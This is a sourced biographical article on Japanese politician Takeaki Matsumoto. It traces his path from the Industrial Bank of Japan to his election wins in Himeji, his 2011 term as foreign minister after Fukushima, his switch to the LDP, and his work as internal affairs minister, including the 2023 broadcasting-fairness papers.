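# Takeaki Matsumoto: his career from the Industrial Bank of Japan to Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications

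## How did Takeaki Matsumoto get from banking into parliament?

Takeaki Matsumoto (25 April 1959 – 27 July 2026) was a Japanese banker who became a politician. From June 2000 to January 2026 he sat in the House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful chamber of Japan's parliament, the Diet. He was foreign minister from 9 March to 2 September 2011, in a government of the centre-left Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ). After moving to the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), he served twice as Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, from 21 November 2022 to 13 September 2023 and from 14 December 2023 to 1 October 2024.

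Matsumoto's father belonged to the LDP, but Matsumoto entered parliament by defeating an LDP incumbent and spent his first fifteen years there opposing the party. This had a lot to do with how Japan elects its lower house.

### The two parties and the voting system

The LDP has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Tani wrote in *Political Realignment in Hyogo and Okayama* that its hold lasted so long that some people took one-party dominance for a natural product of the country's political culture. The party lost power in 1993 and returned to government within a year, but by then its opponents had pushed through a new electoral law. The reformers wanted governments to change hands, as 大川 (2014) explains in *「改革」をめぐる政治過程*, a study of Japanese reform politics. The DPJ took its lasting form in 1998, when several opposition groups merged, and it became the LDP's main rival. It won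 power in 2009 and lost it in 2012.

Before the 1994 electoral reform, Himeji, in Hyogo Prefecture in western Japan, was in a district with four seats. Each voter had one vote and the top four candidates won, so a large party could run several candidates. The reform replaced such districts with single-seat ones and added seats that parties fill from lists, in proportion to their vote in each of eleven regional blocks. Each voter now casts two ballots, one for a local candidate and one for a party. Each election from 2000 to 2009 filled 300 district seats and 180 list seats.

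A candidate may stand in a district and on the party's list at once. Parties often give many of these double candidates the same rank. Those who win their districts drop off the list, and the others are ordered by how narrowly they lost, measured by dividing the loser's votes by the winner's. A candidate who narrowly loses a district therefore has a fair chance of entering parliament anyway. Independents have no second chance because they aren't on a party list. Matsumoto experienced both situations.

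### A law degree, a bank and his father's office

Matsumoto, a native of Tokyo, passed the top-level recruitment examination for the national civil service in October 1981, according to his fullest official CV, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Minister for Foreign Affairs*. He graduated from the University of Tokyo's law faculty in March 1982. The examination had opened the way to a career in the senior bureaucracy, but he chose the Industrial Bank of Japan instead and started there in April.

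The state founded the Industrial Bank of Japan in 1902 to finance industries it considered strategic. After the Second World War it became one of a handful of long-term credit banks, whose loans paid for much of the country's industrial growth. By 1982 that business was in decline. ESRI's *箭内昇氏ヒアリングの趣旨*, a summary by the Cabinet Office's research institute of an interview with Noboru Yanai, a banker at the competing Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, describes what changed. From the 1970s heavy industry increasingly raised long-term money by issuing shares and bonds, and borrowed less from the banks. Yanai's bank shifted towards property lending in the bubble of the late 1980s, accumulated bad debts when the bubble burst, and failed in 1998.

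The Industrial Bank of Japan escaped that fate. In 1989, at the height of the bubble, it was among the world's most valuable companies. At the start of the 2000s, it merged with two other large banks, Dai-Ichi Kangyo and Fuji, to form the Mizuho group. Mizuho Bank is now one of Japan's three "megabanks" (Jiji Press, *Ex-Japan Foreign Min. Takeaki Matsumoto Dies at 67*, 2026).

Little is documented about Matsumoto's work at the bank. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists two workplaces, the headquarters and the Osaka branch. Its later, shorter CV, *MATSUMOTO Takeaki*, gives only the date he joined. Neither gives a department, rank or client. Profiles of him routinely mention his banking career, and it is reasonable to suppose that those seven years helped when he later sat on the lower house's financial committee, but there is no evidence of which lessons he applied there.

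Takeaki Matsumoto went to work for his father in August 1989. Juro Matsumoto, a senior LDP member of the House of Representatives, had just become head of the Defense Agency, the forerunner of today's Ministry of Defense, and hired his son as special assistant. Juro's term at the agency ended in February 1990, and that same month Takeaki became his secretary in parliament, a common apprenticeship for Japanese politicians. The official CVs then skip ten years to Takeaki's first election victory, omitting how long he stayed with his father and his first attempt at a seat.

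Matsumoto's mother also came from a political family. Through her, he is a great-great-grandson of Hirobumi Ito, Japan's first prime minister, and several of his ancestors and relatives were Japanese diplomats, according to Zhengzhou Evening News' *日本新外相是他——松本刚明* (2011).

Coming from a political family helps a candidate win votes. Japanese commentators say a candidate needs three things: *jiban*, a support organisation in the district; *kanban*, a well-known name; and *kaban*, literally a briefcase, meaning campaign money. Politicians' children can inherit two or all three without having worked for them, and 田村, in *世襲政治の研究*, a study of hereditary politics, gives this as a main reason the practice is so harshly criticised. Matsumoto certainly had the name, but it is much harder to say how many of his father's supporters followed him when he ran against his father's party.

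### Five contests in Himeji

Matsumoto first stood in October 1996, in the first election under the new rules. He ran as an independent in Hyogo's 11th district, which covered Himeji, and came fourth of five. The LDP's candidate was Toru Toida, who also came from a political family. His father, Saburo Toida, had been health minister. Matsumoto and Toida ran against each other again in the next four elections.

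| Election | Matsumoto | Toida (LDP) | Outcome for Matsumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | 27,371 (13.8%), independent | 64,896 (32.8%) | Lost |
| June 2000 | 101,566 (47.4%), DPJ | 87,624 (40.9%) | Won the district |
| November 2003 | 112,898 (52.6%), DPJ | 89,159 (41.6%) | Won the district |
| September 2005 | 110,966 (46.5%), DPJ | 113,401 (47.5%) | Lost the district, kept a seat through the party list |
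| August 2009 | 146,058 (61.3%), DPJ | 86,203 (36.2%) | Won the district |

In 1996, Toida beat the runner-up, from the New Frontier Party, by only 3,711 votes, and an earlier party also called Democratic took another 14.3 percent. Toida won with less than a third of the vote because his opponents split the rest. The New Frontier Party broke up at the end of 1997, and many of its members ended up in the enlarged DPJ of 1998, which Matsumoto joined that year.

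Neither official CV gives a reason for Matsumoto joining his father's opponents, and nor do the 2011 press profile or the Jiji obituary. The field of candidates suggests a practical one. The LDP could nominate only one candidate in a single-seat district, and in Himeji that was Toida, who by 1998 was the sitting member. An LDP politician's son who wanted to represent the city could wait, run elsewhere or join another party. Under the old four-seat system, Matsumoto might not have had to choose. This is a guess from circumstances, and his convictions may have mattered as much. The DPJ of those years included many former LDP politicians and people with conservative views on defence, so he did not have to move to the left to join it.

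The new party label greatly improved his chances. In June 2000 he won by almost 14,000 votes, even though Toida received nearly 23,000 more votes than he had in 1996. In 2003 Matsumoto increased his margin to almost 24,000. The two results are directly comparable because the redrawing of district boundaries before the 2003 election did not affect Hyogo, as *衆議院議員総選挙*, the official report on that election by Kasai City in Hyogo, records.

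Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi of the LDP called the September 2005 election nearly two years early, after the upper house voted down bills to privatise the post office. iiab.live's *2005 Japanese general election* links that defeat to strong opposition inside his own party. Koizumi made the election a contest over reform, and the LDP won 296 of the 480 seats. In Himeji, turnout rose by about six points, to 64 percent. Matsumoto's vote fell by fewer than 2,000 from 2003, while Toida's rose by about 24,200, almost exactly the increase in total valid votes. These net figures cannot show how any individual voted, but they are consistent with Koizumi bringing out new voters more than converting Matsumoto's.

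Matsumoto lost to Toida by 2,435 votes. He had won 97.9 percent as many votes as Toida, which gave him about as strong a claim to a list seat as a defeated candidate can have, and he returned to parliament through the DPJ's list for Kinki, the regional block around Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe. Without that seat, his rise inside the party would presumably have stopped. In 2009, when the DPJ won 308 seats and removed the LDP from office, he won the district back by nearly 60,000 votes.

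### Policy chief, committee chair, vice minister

The month he lost his district, Matsumoto became the DPJ's policy chief. He chaired the Policy Research Committee, where the party's lawmakers worked out their position on government bills and drew up alternatives. The job was senior, but the party had been weakened by the Koizumi landslide, which left it with 113 seats. Its new leader, Seiji Maehara, was in his early forties and known for his interest in defence. He resigned within seven months, and Ichiro Ozawa, a veteran who had once been among the LDP's most powerful figures, replaced him. Matsumoto kept the policy post until 2007. Zhengzhou Evening News reported in 2011 that he was on fairly close terms with Ozawa, which may help to explain why he lasted under two such different leaders.

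The rest of his party record is mostly technical. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists him as a former chair of the DPJ's committee on administrative reform and a former vice chair of its committees on pensions and taxation. He also held the defence portfolio in the party's "Next Cabinet", its version of a shadow cabinet, shadowing the job his father had once done. In the House he was a director of the committees on security and on financial affairs, and of special committees on disasters and on the response to armed attack. Directors negotiate a committee's timetable and agenda for their parties.

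After the DPJ took power, this kind of negotiation became his main work. In September 2009 he became chair of the House steering committee (officially the Committee on Rules and Administration), which decides when the full chamber meets, what it takes up and how long each party can speak. The post rarely makes a politician famous, but it matters to a government with many bills to pass, because an opposition without enough votes to defeat a bill can still use up the time available for voting on it. The chair has to find terms that both sides will accept.

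In September 2010 he became State Secretary for Foreign Affairs, also translated as senior vice minister, a post held by a politician who ranks directly below the minister. Matsumoto was one of two state secretaries, alongside Yutaka Banno, and served under Maehara, his former party leader. It was his first government post. Six months later, Maehara resigned over an illegal donation, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan promoted Matsumoto to replace him. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *平成23年版外交青書（外交青書2011）の刊行に当たって* (2011), the foreword to its annual survey of diplomacy, Matsumoto wrote that he would draw on his experience under Maehara. Some DPJ lawmakers thought it too early to give so important a ministry to someone who had entered parliament only in 2000, according to the Xinhua report in Zhengzhou Evening News.

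The news agency AFP published a short profile of him for foreign readers that month, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. It describes an earnest "policy wonk" from an illustrious family, with expertise in diplomacy, defence and finance, and contrasts him with Maehara, who came from a humble home and had worked his way through school. Most of the description of his character comes from Tsuyoshi Takagi, a conservative lawmaker who had served with Matsumoto on a cross-party committee. Matsumoto's office gave his hobbies as reading and swimming, but Takagi said, "I'd prefer to say his hobby is policy." Takagi called him industrious, patient and straight-laced, a man who "hates anything that's dishonest" and seldom let others see that he was upset, but who might be somewhat inflexible.

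One acquaintance's opinion is weak evidence of character, though this one came from outside Matsumoto's party and included a criticism. It also matches how Matsumoto liked to present himself. His official text for a much later campaign, Hyogo Prefecture's *日本と姫路のために クリーンで確かな国政の力*, has the word "clean" in its headline and states that he obeyed the law on political money. The AFP portrait also cites his website, where Matsumoto recalled once speaking with a member of the Kennedy family, which lost two brothers to assassins. He wrote that his ancestor Ito, whom a Korean nationalist killed in Harbin in 1909, "was also assassinated", and that it had made him think about "one's duty and destiny".

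## What did he do as foreign minister in 2011, and why did he change parties?

Matsumoto became foreign minister after his predecessor, Maehara, resigned on 6 March over a donation of ¥250,000, about $3,000 at the time. The donor was a South Korean resident of Japan who used a Japanese name, according to The Japan Times' *Matsumoto new foreign minister* (2011), and the political funds law forbids politicians to take money from foreign nationals. The donation had come up in a parliamentary budget committee in early March. Yamaguchi (2011), reporting for the Associated Press, described Maehara as a leading candidate to succeed Kan, whose approval rating had fallen below 20 percent.

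Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, also ran the Foreign Ministry for three days. A reporter asked why Matsumoto, the deputy, had not stood in, and got no real answer. On 9 March Kan gave Matsumoto the job. Edano said the prime minister valued his ability and knowledge and wanted to continue the existing diplomacy. The Hindu reported that observers saw Matsumoto as pro-American and unlikely to change the direction of foreign policy.

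At his first press conference, Matsumoto expressed regret at Maehara's resignation and promised to continue his work, above all on the American alliance and on "economic diplomacy", which covered trade agreements, infrastructure exports and secure supplies of energy and food. *Press Conference by the Assistant Press Secretary, 10 March 2011*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, also reports that on his first full morning the US Assistant Secretary of State, Kurt Campbell, came to apologise for remarks about Okinawans attributed to the head of the State Department's Japan office, whom Washington had replaced. Matsumoto told him that the remarks, if authentic, were unacceptable, but that the quick apology showed how much the United States valued the relationship.

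The next day, 11 March, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan and left about 18,000 people dead or missing. The tsunami also disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. For most of the next six months, Matsumoto's job was to explain the disaster to other governments.

### Offers of help and complaints about information

He started in Paris, where the foreign ministers of the G8 (today's G7 plus Russia) met on 14 and 15 March. Their most urgent subject was Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi was fighting an uprising, but they also wanted to know what was happening at Fukushima. Matsumoto told them that the disaster was beyond anything Japan had imagined and described the state of the plant, according to the Embassy of Japan in Egypt's *G8 Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2011). When discussing the Arab uprisings, he cited Asian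 countries that had gradually become democratic as they grew richer. He also asked for support over North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens and its nuclear and missile programmes.

The chair's summary, reproduced in the G7 Research Group's *G8 Meeting of Foreign Ministers* (2011), offered Japan "every help" and expressed "full confidence" in its government. The ministers agreed that the UN Security Council should put more pressure on Gaddafi and condemned North Korea's uranium enrichment.

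Japan received offers of help from 163 countries and regions and 43 international organisations, according to *海外からの支援受入れ*, a review its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2011. It accepted rescue or medical teams from 29 countries, regions and organisations, and goods from 63. An offer went first to the Foreign Ministry, through an embassy. The emergency headquarters in the prime minister's office then decided whether to accept it, and the ministry passed on the answer.

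Matching the offers to needs was much harder. More than 30 countries eventually offered medical teams, but when officials first asked local governments what they needed, the disaster area was too chaotic for them to reply specifically. The need for goods changed daily, and many offers lacked detail. The ministry also sent liaison officers with the foreign rescue teams, and admitted that it had prepared these officers poorly. It recommended that liaison officers carry tents, food and satellite phones, and that the government list in advance the goods it could easily accept.

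The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Foreign governments frustrated with Japan* (2011) described one such delay. Russia had two cargo aircraft with medicine and blankets on standby from Wednesday 16 March, but they could not leave until Friday because Japanese aviation authorities and airports were slow to give permission. Diplomatic sources blamed crowded airports, but the newspaper pointed out that Niigata, where Russia had asked to land, was taking extra Chinese charter flights at the time.

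The Yomiuri also criticised how the government shared information. The government took several hours to announce the first hydrogen explosion at the plant, and American officials were reportedly frustrated by the lack of detail about the reactors. The United States told its citizens to stay about 80 kilometres away, whereas Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres to stay indoors. The Yomiuri suspected that the United States set a wider zone because it distrusted Tokyo, and blamed the DPJ for letting diplomatic channels with Washington weaken.

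Edano replied that the government based its measures on expert analysis and the available data. Yukiya Amano, a former Japanese diplomat who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that Japan's actions met the agency's standards. Neither reply covered the delay in announcing the explosion. How much of this was Matsumoto's fault is a separate question, because his ministry could pass on only the information it received. The reactor data came from the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and from a nuclear regulator under the economy ministry.

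### A promise in Kyoto and the water release

China and South Korea made the same complaint, and on 19 March their foreign ministers came to Kyoto. Japan had already postponed the meeting twice and cut it from two days to one. The Japan Times' *Fukushima fallout the stark backdrop to Seoul-Beijing-Tokyo summit* (2011) describes rising public concern about radiation in all three countries. Deccan Herald reported that the disaster pushed the countries' territorial disputes almost entirely off the agenda. Relations with China had been tense since collisions at sea near disputed islands the year before, but the Chinese minister, Yang Jiechi, now invited Matsumoto and Kan to visit.

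Matsumoto chaired the meeting, briefed his guests on the plant and assured them that Japan would share information quickly, according to The Japan Times' *Trilateral meet agrees on nuclear safety info, disaster response steps* (2011). The three ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on disasters and nuclear safety, but left concrete results to their leaders' summit in May.

Sixteen days later TEPCO began releasing more than 10,000 tons of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific. It needed the storage space for water with much higher radioactivity, which had flooded the turbine buildings and was blocking repairs to the cooling systems. South Korea objected that Japan had not properly explained the release in advance.

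Matsumoto defended the release the next day, 5 April, in remarks carried by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011). He said that the water posed "no significant health threats" and that Japan had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo hours before the release began. He also said that Japan had notified the IAEA in accordance with a 1986 convention and had not violated it. The convention requires a country to notify affected states of a nuclear accident that may send harmful radiation across a border.

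His colleagues were more apologetic. Edano admitted on 6 April that the explanation to fishermen and neighbouring countries had been "insufficient" (*Japan contrite over water dump*, 2011), and he ordered the foreign and economy ministries to take extra care to inform South Korea, Russia and China. An unnamed ministry source told Kyodo that it was hard to share information faster when the situation changed "minute by minute" (*Japan to improve notification to foreign governments on nuke crisis*, 2011).

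The facts are also disputed. A South Korean official said that Japan had described Korea as the first country it informed *after* the release. According to Tsuboya and Nishikawa's *Government admits failures in Fukushima crisis*, the Japanese government conceded in a later report that it had failed to notify South Korea and Russia in advance. Matsumoto may have meant a general briefing for embassies rather than a direct warning to the neighbours most concerned. Even so, the report weakens his defence, and he had promised the South Koreans prompt information little more than two weeks earlier.

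### Contesting import limits

Many countries were by then restricting Japanese food, and some were wary of industrial goods too. Matsumoto considered some restrictions reasonable and set out to reverse those he considered "excessive". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Press Conference by Minister for Foreign Affairs Takeaki Matsumoto, April 1, 2011* describes how embassies abroad found out what each country required and the ministry passed this on to Japanese industry. He had the ministries involved meet on 31 March to coordinate their response. They were preparing certificates of origin so that exporters could prove their food came from an unaffected region. Fourteen foreign embassies in Tokyo were still closed that day.

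He also asked Clinton in person, in Washington, for American help against restrictions based on unfounded information, as The Japan Times' *Trusting imports from Japan* (2011) reported in May.

He made his fullest case in the International Herald Tribune at the end of April, and the Embassy of Japan in Cuba's *Japan is Open for Business* (2011) summarises it. He wrote that the plant had released most of its radioactive material in the first few days, and that radiation in Tokyo had never reached a level that endangered health. Food above the legal limit could not be sold in Japan, let alone exported. Factories outside the exclusion zone made industrial goods indoors, and the port of Yokohama had begun certifying radiation measurements for ships and containers. He asked readers to trust international bodies over sensational reporting, and said that people who wanted to help Japan should visit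 and buy its products.

Most of this could be checked, and it was a better argument than a general plea for sympathy. But the promise about food proved overconfident. In July, inspectors found that beef with too much radioactive caesium had already reached Japanese shops. The United States did not lift its last Fukushima-related food restrictions until 2021, and the European Union did not do so until 2023.

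### The Washington talks

On 21 June, Matsumoto and the defence minister, Toshimi Kitazawa, met Clinton and the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, in Washington to discuss the alliance. It was the first such "2+2" meeting since the DPJ took power. The hardest subject was Futenma, a US Marine air station in the middle of a city on Okinawa. The two countries had agreed in 2006 to replace it by 2014 with a new base at Henoko, on a less crowded part of the island. The DPJ's first prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, had promised to move it off Okinawa, then gave up and resigned in 2010.

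In *Progress on the Realignment of U.S. Forces in Japan* (2011), the four ministers settled the design of the replacement base, with two 1,800-metre runways in a V shape, mostly on land reclaimed from the sea. They replaced the 2014 deadline with "the earliest possible date" after 2014. They also confirmed that about 8,000 Marines would move to Guam, but only if there was tangible progress on the replacement base.

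Their broader *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2011) updated the alliance's common goals. It called on China to be more open about its military build-up, promoted three-way security ties with each of Australia, South Korea and India, and set up regular talks on how American forces, including nuclear ones, deter attacks on Japan. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Press Conference by the Deputy Press Secretary, 23 June 2011* records Matsumoto saying afterwards that people had never felt the alliance's importance so strongly. American forces had just carried out a huge relief operation in the disaster area. He also said the two governments had to preserve deterrence and reduce the burden of the bases on Okinawa.

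Okinawa's governor, Hirokazu Nakaima, objected strongly to the runway plan, which Ryukyu Shimpo (2011) reported under the headline "Incomprehensible!". The state needed his permission to fill in the sea, which Matsumoto and his colleagues had not secured when they agreed on the plan. Nakaima gave it only in December 2013.

Matsumoto left office with the rest of Kan's cabinet on 2 September, after less than six months. He continued to favour a close military alliance, and four years later this view put him at odds with his party.

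### Leaving the DPJ

The DPJ lost power in December 2012, when it fell to 57 seats. Matsumoto was one of only 27 DPJ candidates to win a district, and he held Himeji again in 2014. He left the party in 2015 because of its cooperation with the Japanese Communist Party, according to Jiji Press. Other accounts add that he disagreed with the DPJ's opposition to that year's security legislation.

The Diet passed the legislation on 19 September 2015. It allowed Japan to use force in limited cases to defend another country under attack, which earlier governments had said the constitution forbade. It also created a permanent law for sending Japanese forces abroad to support foreign militaries. Previously, each such mission had needed its own temporary law.

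The DPJ opposed the bills. プレス民主 (2015), a party newsletter from the lawmaker Atsushi Oshima, explains one of the party's worries about the permanent law. The law required a UN resolution before Japan sent troops, but some resolutions authorise war, as in the Gulf in 1990, and others only urge countries to do more against terrorism.

After the vote on the bills, the Communists proposed a coalition government with the DPJ and others to repeal the legislation, along with cooperation at elections. Their long-term aims included ending the security treaty with the United States and dissolving Japan's armed forces. The party's leader, Kazuo Shii, offered to freeze those aims while in coalition, but 加藤成一 (2015), in *日本共産党提唱「国民連合政府」への疑問*, was sceptical of such an abrupt change. On 18 October, DPJ and Communist lawmakers spoke at the same rally in Tokyo, according to *Lawmakers of five opposition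 parties in anti-war rally* (2015) from Japan Press Weekly, a news service close to the Communists.

### Conviction or electoral advantage?

His convictions explain his exit from the DPJ fairly well. Matsumoto had shadowed the defence portfolio for the party, and as foreign minister he had signed a statement that called for closer joint planning and operations with American forces. Working with a party that wanted to end the alliance would have fit poorly with that record. His record on the bills is less useful as evidence, because the DPJ and other opposition parties walked out of the lower house before its vote in July 2015.

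Leaving the DPJ could have hurt or helped him electorally. Cooperation with the Communists usually meant that they withdrew candidates in some districts and left their voters to the DPJ, so he gave up a possible source of votes. As an independent, he also had no party list to save him if he narrowly lost, as one had in 2005. But he may have feared that conservative voters in Himeji would desert a candidate allied with the Communists. He had won there even in his party's worst defeat, which suggests that many people were voting for him more than for the DPJ.

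The advantage of his next move is much clearer. He joined the LDP in September 2017, weeks before a general election, while the DPJ's successor was breaking apart. The LDP could offer him a strong party label and a place on its list. The obstacle of 1998 was also gone, because he now held the Himeji seat himself. He won the district for his new party that October.

Agreement on defence would have made the LDP a natural choice for Matsumoto, but he could still have stayed out of it. Maehara, whose foreign policy he had promised to continue, remained in the opposition and was leading it when Matsumoto joined the LDP. Matsumoto most likely left the DPJ mainly over policy and timed his move to the LDP with the election in mind. This is an inference from timing and circumstances. Jiji Press reports his reason for leaving without quoting him, and the Prime Minister's Office of Japan gives the date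 he joined the LDP but omits his exit from the DPJ and his two years as an independent.

In October 2018 he became acting chair of the LDP's Policy Research Council, which examines government bills before they go to the Diet. The work was similar to what he had done as the DPJ's policy chief. A year later he became chair of the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee. He won his eighth term in October 2021 and entered Fumio Kishida's cabinet thirteen months later.

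## What did he do as Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications?

The ministry Matsumoto took over in November 2022 was created in January 2001, when the government cut the number of central ministries nearly in half. The new ministry combined three older bodies: the Ministry of Home Affairs, which dealt with local government, elections and fire services; the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications; and an agency that compiled national statistics and evaluated the work of other ministries. One minister therefore covers both local government and television, mostly because the reformers wanted fewer ministries.

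The minister heads a ministry that distributes tax money among local governments, many of which could not pay for basic services without it. The ministry also allocates radio frequencies, licenses broadcasters, supervises telephone companies and oversees the accounts that politicians' support groups must file. The minister attaches a formal opinion to the annual budget of NHK, the public broadcaster, before it goes to the Diet for approval.

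Some of Matsumoto's work as minister combined internal affairs and communications. In his *2023 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting*, Matsumoto (2023) described his part in Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's plan for a "Digital Garden City Nation", which was meant to bring the advantages of city life to the regions. The ministry would extend 5G and fibre-optic networks, spread data centres around the country and help local governments to digitise their work.

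### Replacing Terada

Kishida appointed Matsumoto on 21 November 2022, a day after forcing out Minoru Terada over irregularities in his political funds reports. Terada denied breaking the law and promised to correct the accounts, according to Editorji's *Japan's Prime Minister Fumio Kishida sacks 3rd minister in a month*. Opposition lawmakers considered the matter especially serious because Terada's ministry oversaw such accounts. According to Bernama's *Japan's Kishida appoints new internal affairs minister* (2022), some LDP members also wanted Terada to go because he had not explained his part in the affair.

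Terada was the third minister to leave in a month. The economic revitalisation minister had resigned over his ties to the Unification Church, a religious group under scrutiny for the large donations it collected from followers. The justice minister had resigned after seeming to make light of his duties in carrying out the death penalty. Kishida needed to avoid a fourth resignation because the Diet was in session and he wanted it to pass a supplementary budget and then a law to help victims of the church.

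The Japan News' *Kishida replaces internal affairs minister, 3rd Cabinet member ousted in a month* (2022) gives two explanations for Matsumoto's appointment. Kishida publicly praised his experience in taxation, communications, digital policy and administrative reform, and noted that he had already served in a cabinet. Sources close to the prime minister said he was also chosen because he had no ties to the Unification Church. Matsumoto told reporters that the post was "a very heavy responsibility".

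In his plans for 2023, Matsumoto wanted mobile operators to let each other's customers use their networks in an emergency, after several large network failures in 2022. He promised more help for victims of online abuse and more pressure on platforms to remove it, and the Diet passed a law on harmful posts in 2024. By spring 2023 he was also hosting G7 talks on digital policy and AI. The biggest controversy of his first term concerned events from eight years earlier, under another minister.

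### The broadcasting papers

The Broadcasting Act of 1950 requires Japanese broadcasters to be politically fair. For decades the government judged fairness by a broadcaster's programmes as a whole, an approach it set out in the Diet in 1964. One lopsided programme did not necessarily break the rule if others balanced it.

This distinction matters more in Japan than in countries where an independent regulator licenses broadcasters. Japan had such a regulator for about two years, but abolished it in 1952 and gave its powers to a minister. If the minister could judge a single programme unfair, a politician in the governing party could much more easily threaten a station that had annoyed the government.

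On 2 March 2023, Hiroyuki Konishi, an upper-house member of the Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, released ministry papers about how the rule had changed. They concerned Yosuke Isozaki, an adviser to Shinzo Abe, the prime minister at the time. According to the chronology in the papers, Isozaki's office telephoned the ministry on 26 November 2014, less than three weeks before a general election. Isozaki was unhappy that all the commentators on *Sunday Morning*, a programme on the TBS network, had taken the same position, and he wanted officials to explain what counted as a violation.

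Two days later he met the officials. He did not reject the established interpretation, but he thought the standard for judging programmes as a whole was unclear, and that a single programme could be obviously unfair by itself. He told the officials to consider this. They met again several times, and in mid-January he complained that their comments on his draft were a step backwards. He approved the result on 29 January 2015. The chronology then lists a briefing on 13 February for Sanae Takaichi, the minister for internal affairs at the time.

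On 12 May, Takaichi told a Diet committee that a single programme could, in extreme cases, violate the fairness rule. The Japan Times' *Minister warns that government can shut down broadcasters it feels are biased* (2016) reported that she went further in February 2016, saying stations could be ordered off the air if they kept showing biased programmes and ignored official warnings. She said she did not expect to do this herself, but that there was "no guarantee that future internal affairs ministers won't", and Matsumoto now held that post.

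According to the papers, when one of Abe's secretaries suggested consulting the chief cabinet secretary, Isozaki reportedly replied that he and the prime minister would decide the matter, and threatened that heads would roll if anyone made him lose face. *Broadcasting bullies* (2023), David McNeill's article for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, recounts this exchange. It also reports the press's main fear, that producers who might have to defend every programme separately would start to censor themselves.

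By 2023 Takaichi was economic security minister in the same cabinet as Matsumoto. She called the papers fabricated, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that she promised to resign from parliament if they proved authentic. This put Matsumoto in an awkward position, because his ministry could end a colleague's career by vouching for the papers, but disowning them would mean accusing its own officials of forgery.

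The ministry published the full set of papers on 7 March and acknowledged them as its administrative documents, but this did not establish whether they were accurate. Ministry staff then interviewed the people named in them and issued three reports in less than two weeks.

In its first report, on 10 March, the ministry said it had identified who wrote 22 of the 48 files. It found no sign that anyone had checked the notes with the people quoted in them. In the second report, a week later, the ministry confirmed that Isozaki had contacted officials and met them about the fairness rule. Isozaki agreed that he had suggested a supplementary explanation because the 1964 wording was hard to understand. The ministry concluded that he had not forced anyone to change the interpretation. One official remembered a loud voice and strong language, but regarded this as sharp questioning.

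The officials' evidence on that point needs some caution, because an official who admitted giving in to pressure would also have admitted bending the law. Even if nobody felt forced, an adviser to the prime minister had tried to influence how a ministry explained the law. When interviewed, Isozaki gave only the unclear wording as his reason, but according to the papers, a television programme prompted his first enquiry.

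Takaichi's part was harder to establish. Four of the files concerned her, and the ministry could identify the author of only one, the record of the briefing on 13 February 2015. In the third report, on 22 March, that author said officials could not possibly have left the minister uninformed about something so important. Two colleagues also found it hard to believe that no such briefing had taken place. Two other people listed as present did not remember a briefing on this subject, and one of them thought it had not happened.

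Takaichi accepted that officials might have briefed her about NHK's budget that month, but denied that they had mentioned the fairness rule before the night of 11 May. Her best argument was that she and the officials had worked almost until dawn that night on her answer for the Diet, which would have made no sense if she had approved it in February. Several officials remembered a long night, but she could have heard an outline of the plan in February and still argued over the wording in May.

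The ministry concluded that a briefing on broadcasting had probably taken place on 13 February, but it could not confirm the exact subject. It also could not confirm the telephone calls Takaichi had supposedly made to Abe or his secretary. It found that Isozaki had briefed Abe, though Isozaki refused to describe the conversation.

These findings satisfied few of the government's critics. The opposition lawmaker Kuniyoshi Noda had accused Takaichi on 10 March of insulting the ministry's staff by calling them forgers, and had demanded that she keep her promise to resign. He was speaking in an upper-house debate on local taxes, another of Matsumoto's responsibilities. On 23 March, the Communist lawmaker Gaku Ito reminded the government that the Broadcasting Act was a response to wartime propaganda on the radio. Kishida answered that the law's ideal still stood, according to Japan Press Weekly's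 *JCP urges gov't to abide by Broadcast Act's principle* (2023).

Takaichi did not resign, and she became prime minister in October 2025. The ministry deserves credit for publishing all the papers within five days, even though they embarrassed a serving cabinet minister. The investigation that followed was weaker, because ministry employees questioned people about their own ministry, eight years after the event, and kept the officials anonymous. The ministry issued the reports in its own name, so it is hard to know which of these choices Matsumoto made.

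Matsumoto formally made a related decision, on a request from a member of the public for the ministry's records of its exchanges with the prime minister's office about the fairness rule. In April 2023 the ministry extended its deadline by 176 days, saying that there were a great many documents. In May it released 19 documents, totaling 22 pages. The applicant argued that there must be more, but in July 2024 an official review board ruled that the minister had identified the right documents.

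### Out of office for three months

Kishida reshuffled his cabinet on 13 September 2023 and replaced Matsumoto with Junji Suzuki. In October, Matsumoto became chair of an LDP commission on market competitiveness. He had done similar party policy work for most of his career.

That autumn, prosecutors were investigating LDP factions, the groups within the party that back rival leaders and raise money together. Some had sold tickets to fundraising parties and passed part of the income back to their lawmakers without reporting it. The largest faction, once led by Abe, was at the centre of the scandal. On 14 December, Kishida removed its members from his cabinet, including Suzuki, who had been minister for 92 days, and reappointed Matsumoto.

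Both of Matsumoto's appointments to the ministry followed trouble over political money. Reappointing him was a sensible choice because he already knew the job and could start immediately. Takaichi is the only other person to have held the post twice.

### The Noto earthquake

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, on the Sea of Japan coast, on New Year's Day 2024, less than three weeks after Matsumoto's return. It killed hundreds of people and cut roads, power lines and telephone networks. His ministry was responsible for much of the response.

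Matsumoto described that response in a speech to the ministry's 128 new recruits on 1 April. The ministry's Fire and Disaster Management Agency had immediately sent firefighters from other parts of Japan. Officials worked with telephone companies, broadcasters and the post office to restore their services. The ministry also arranged for staff from elsewhere to help the damaged towns, and gave the towns financial support. It helped that the same minister was responsible for rescue crews, mobile networks and municipal budgets.

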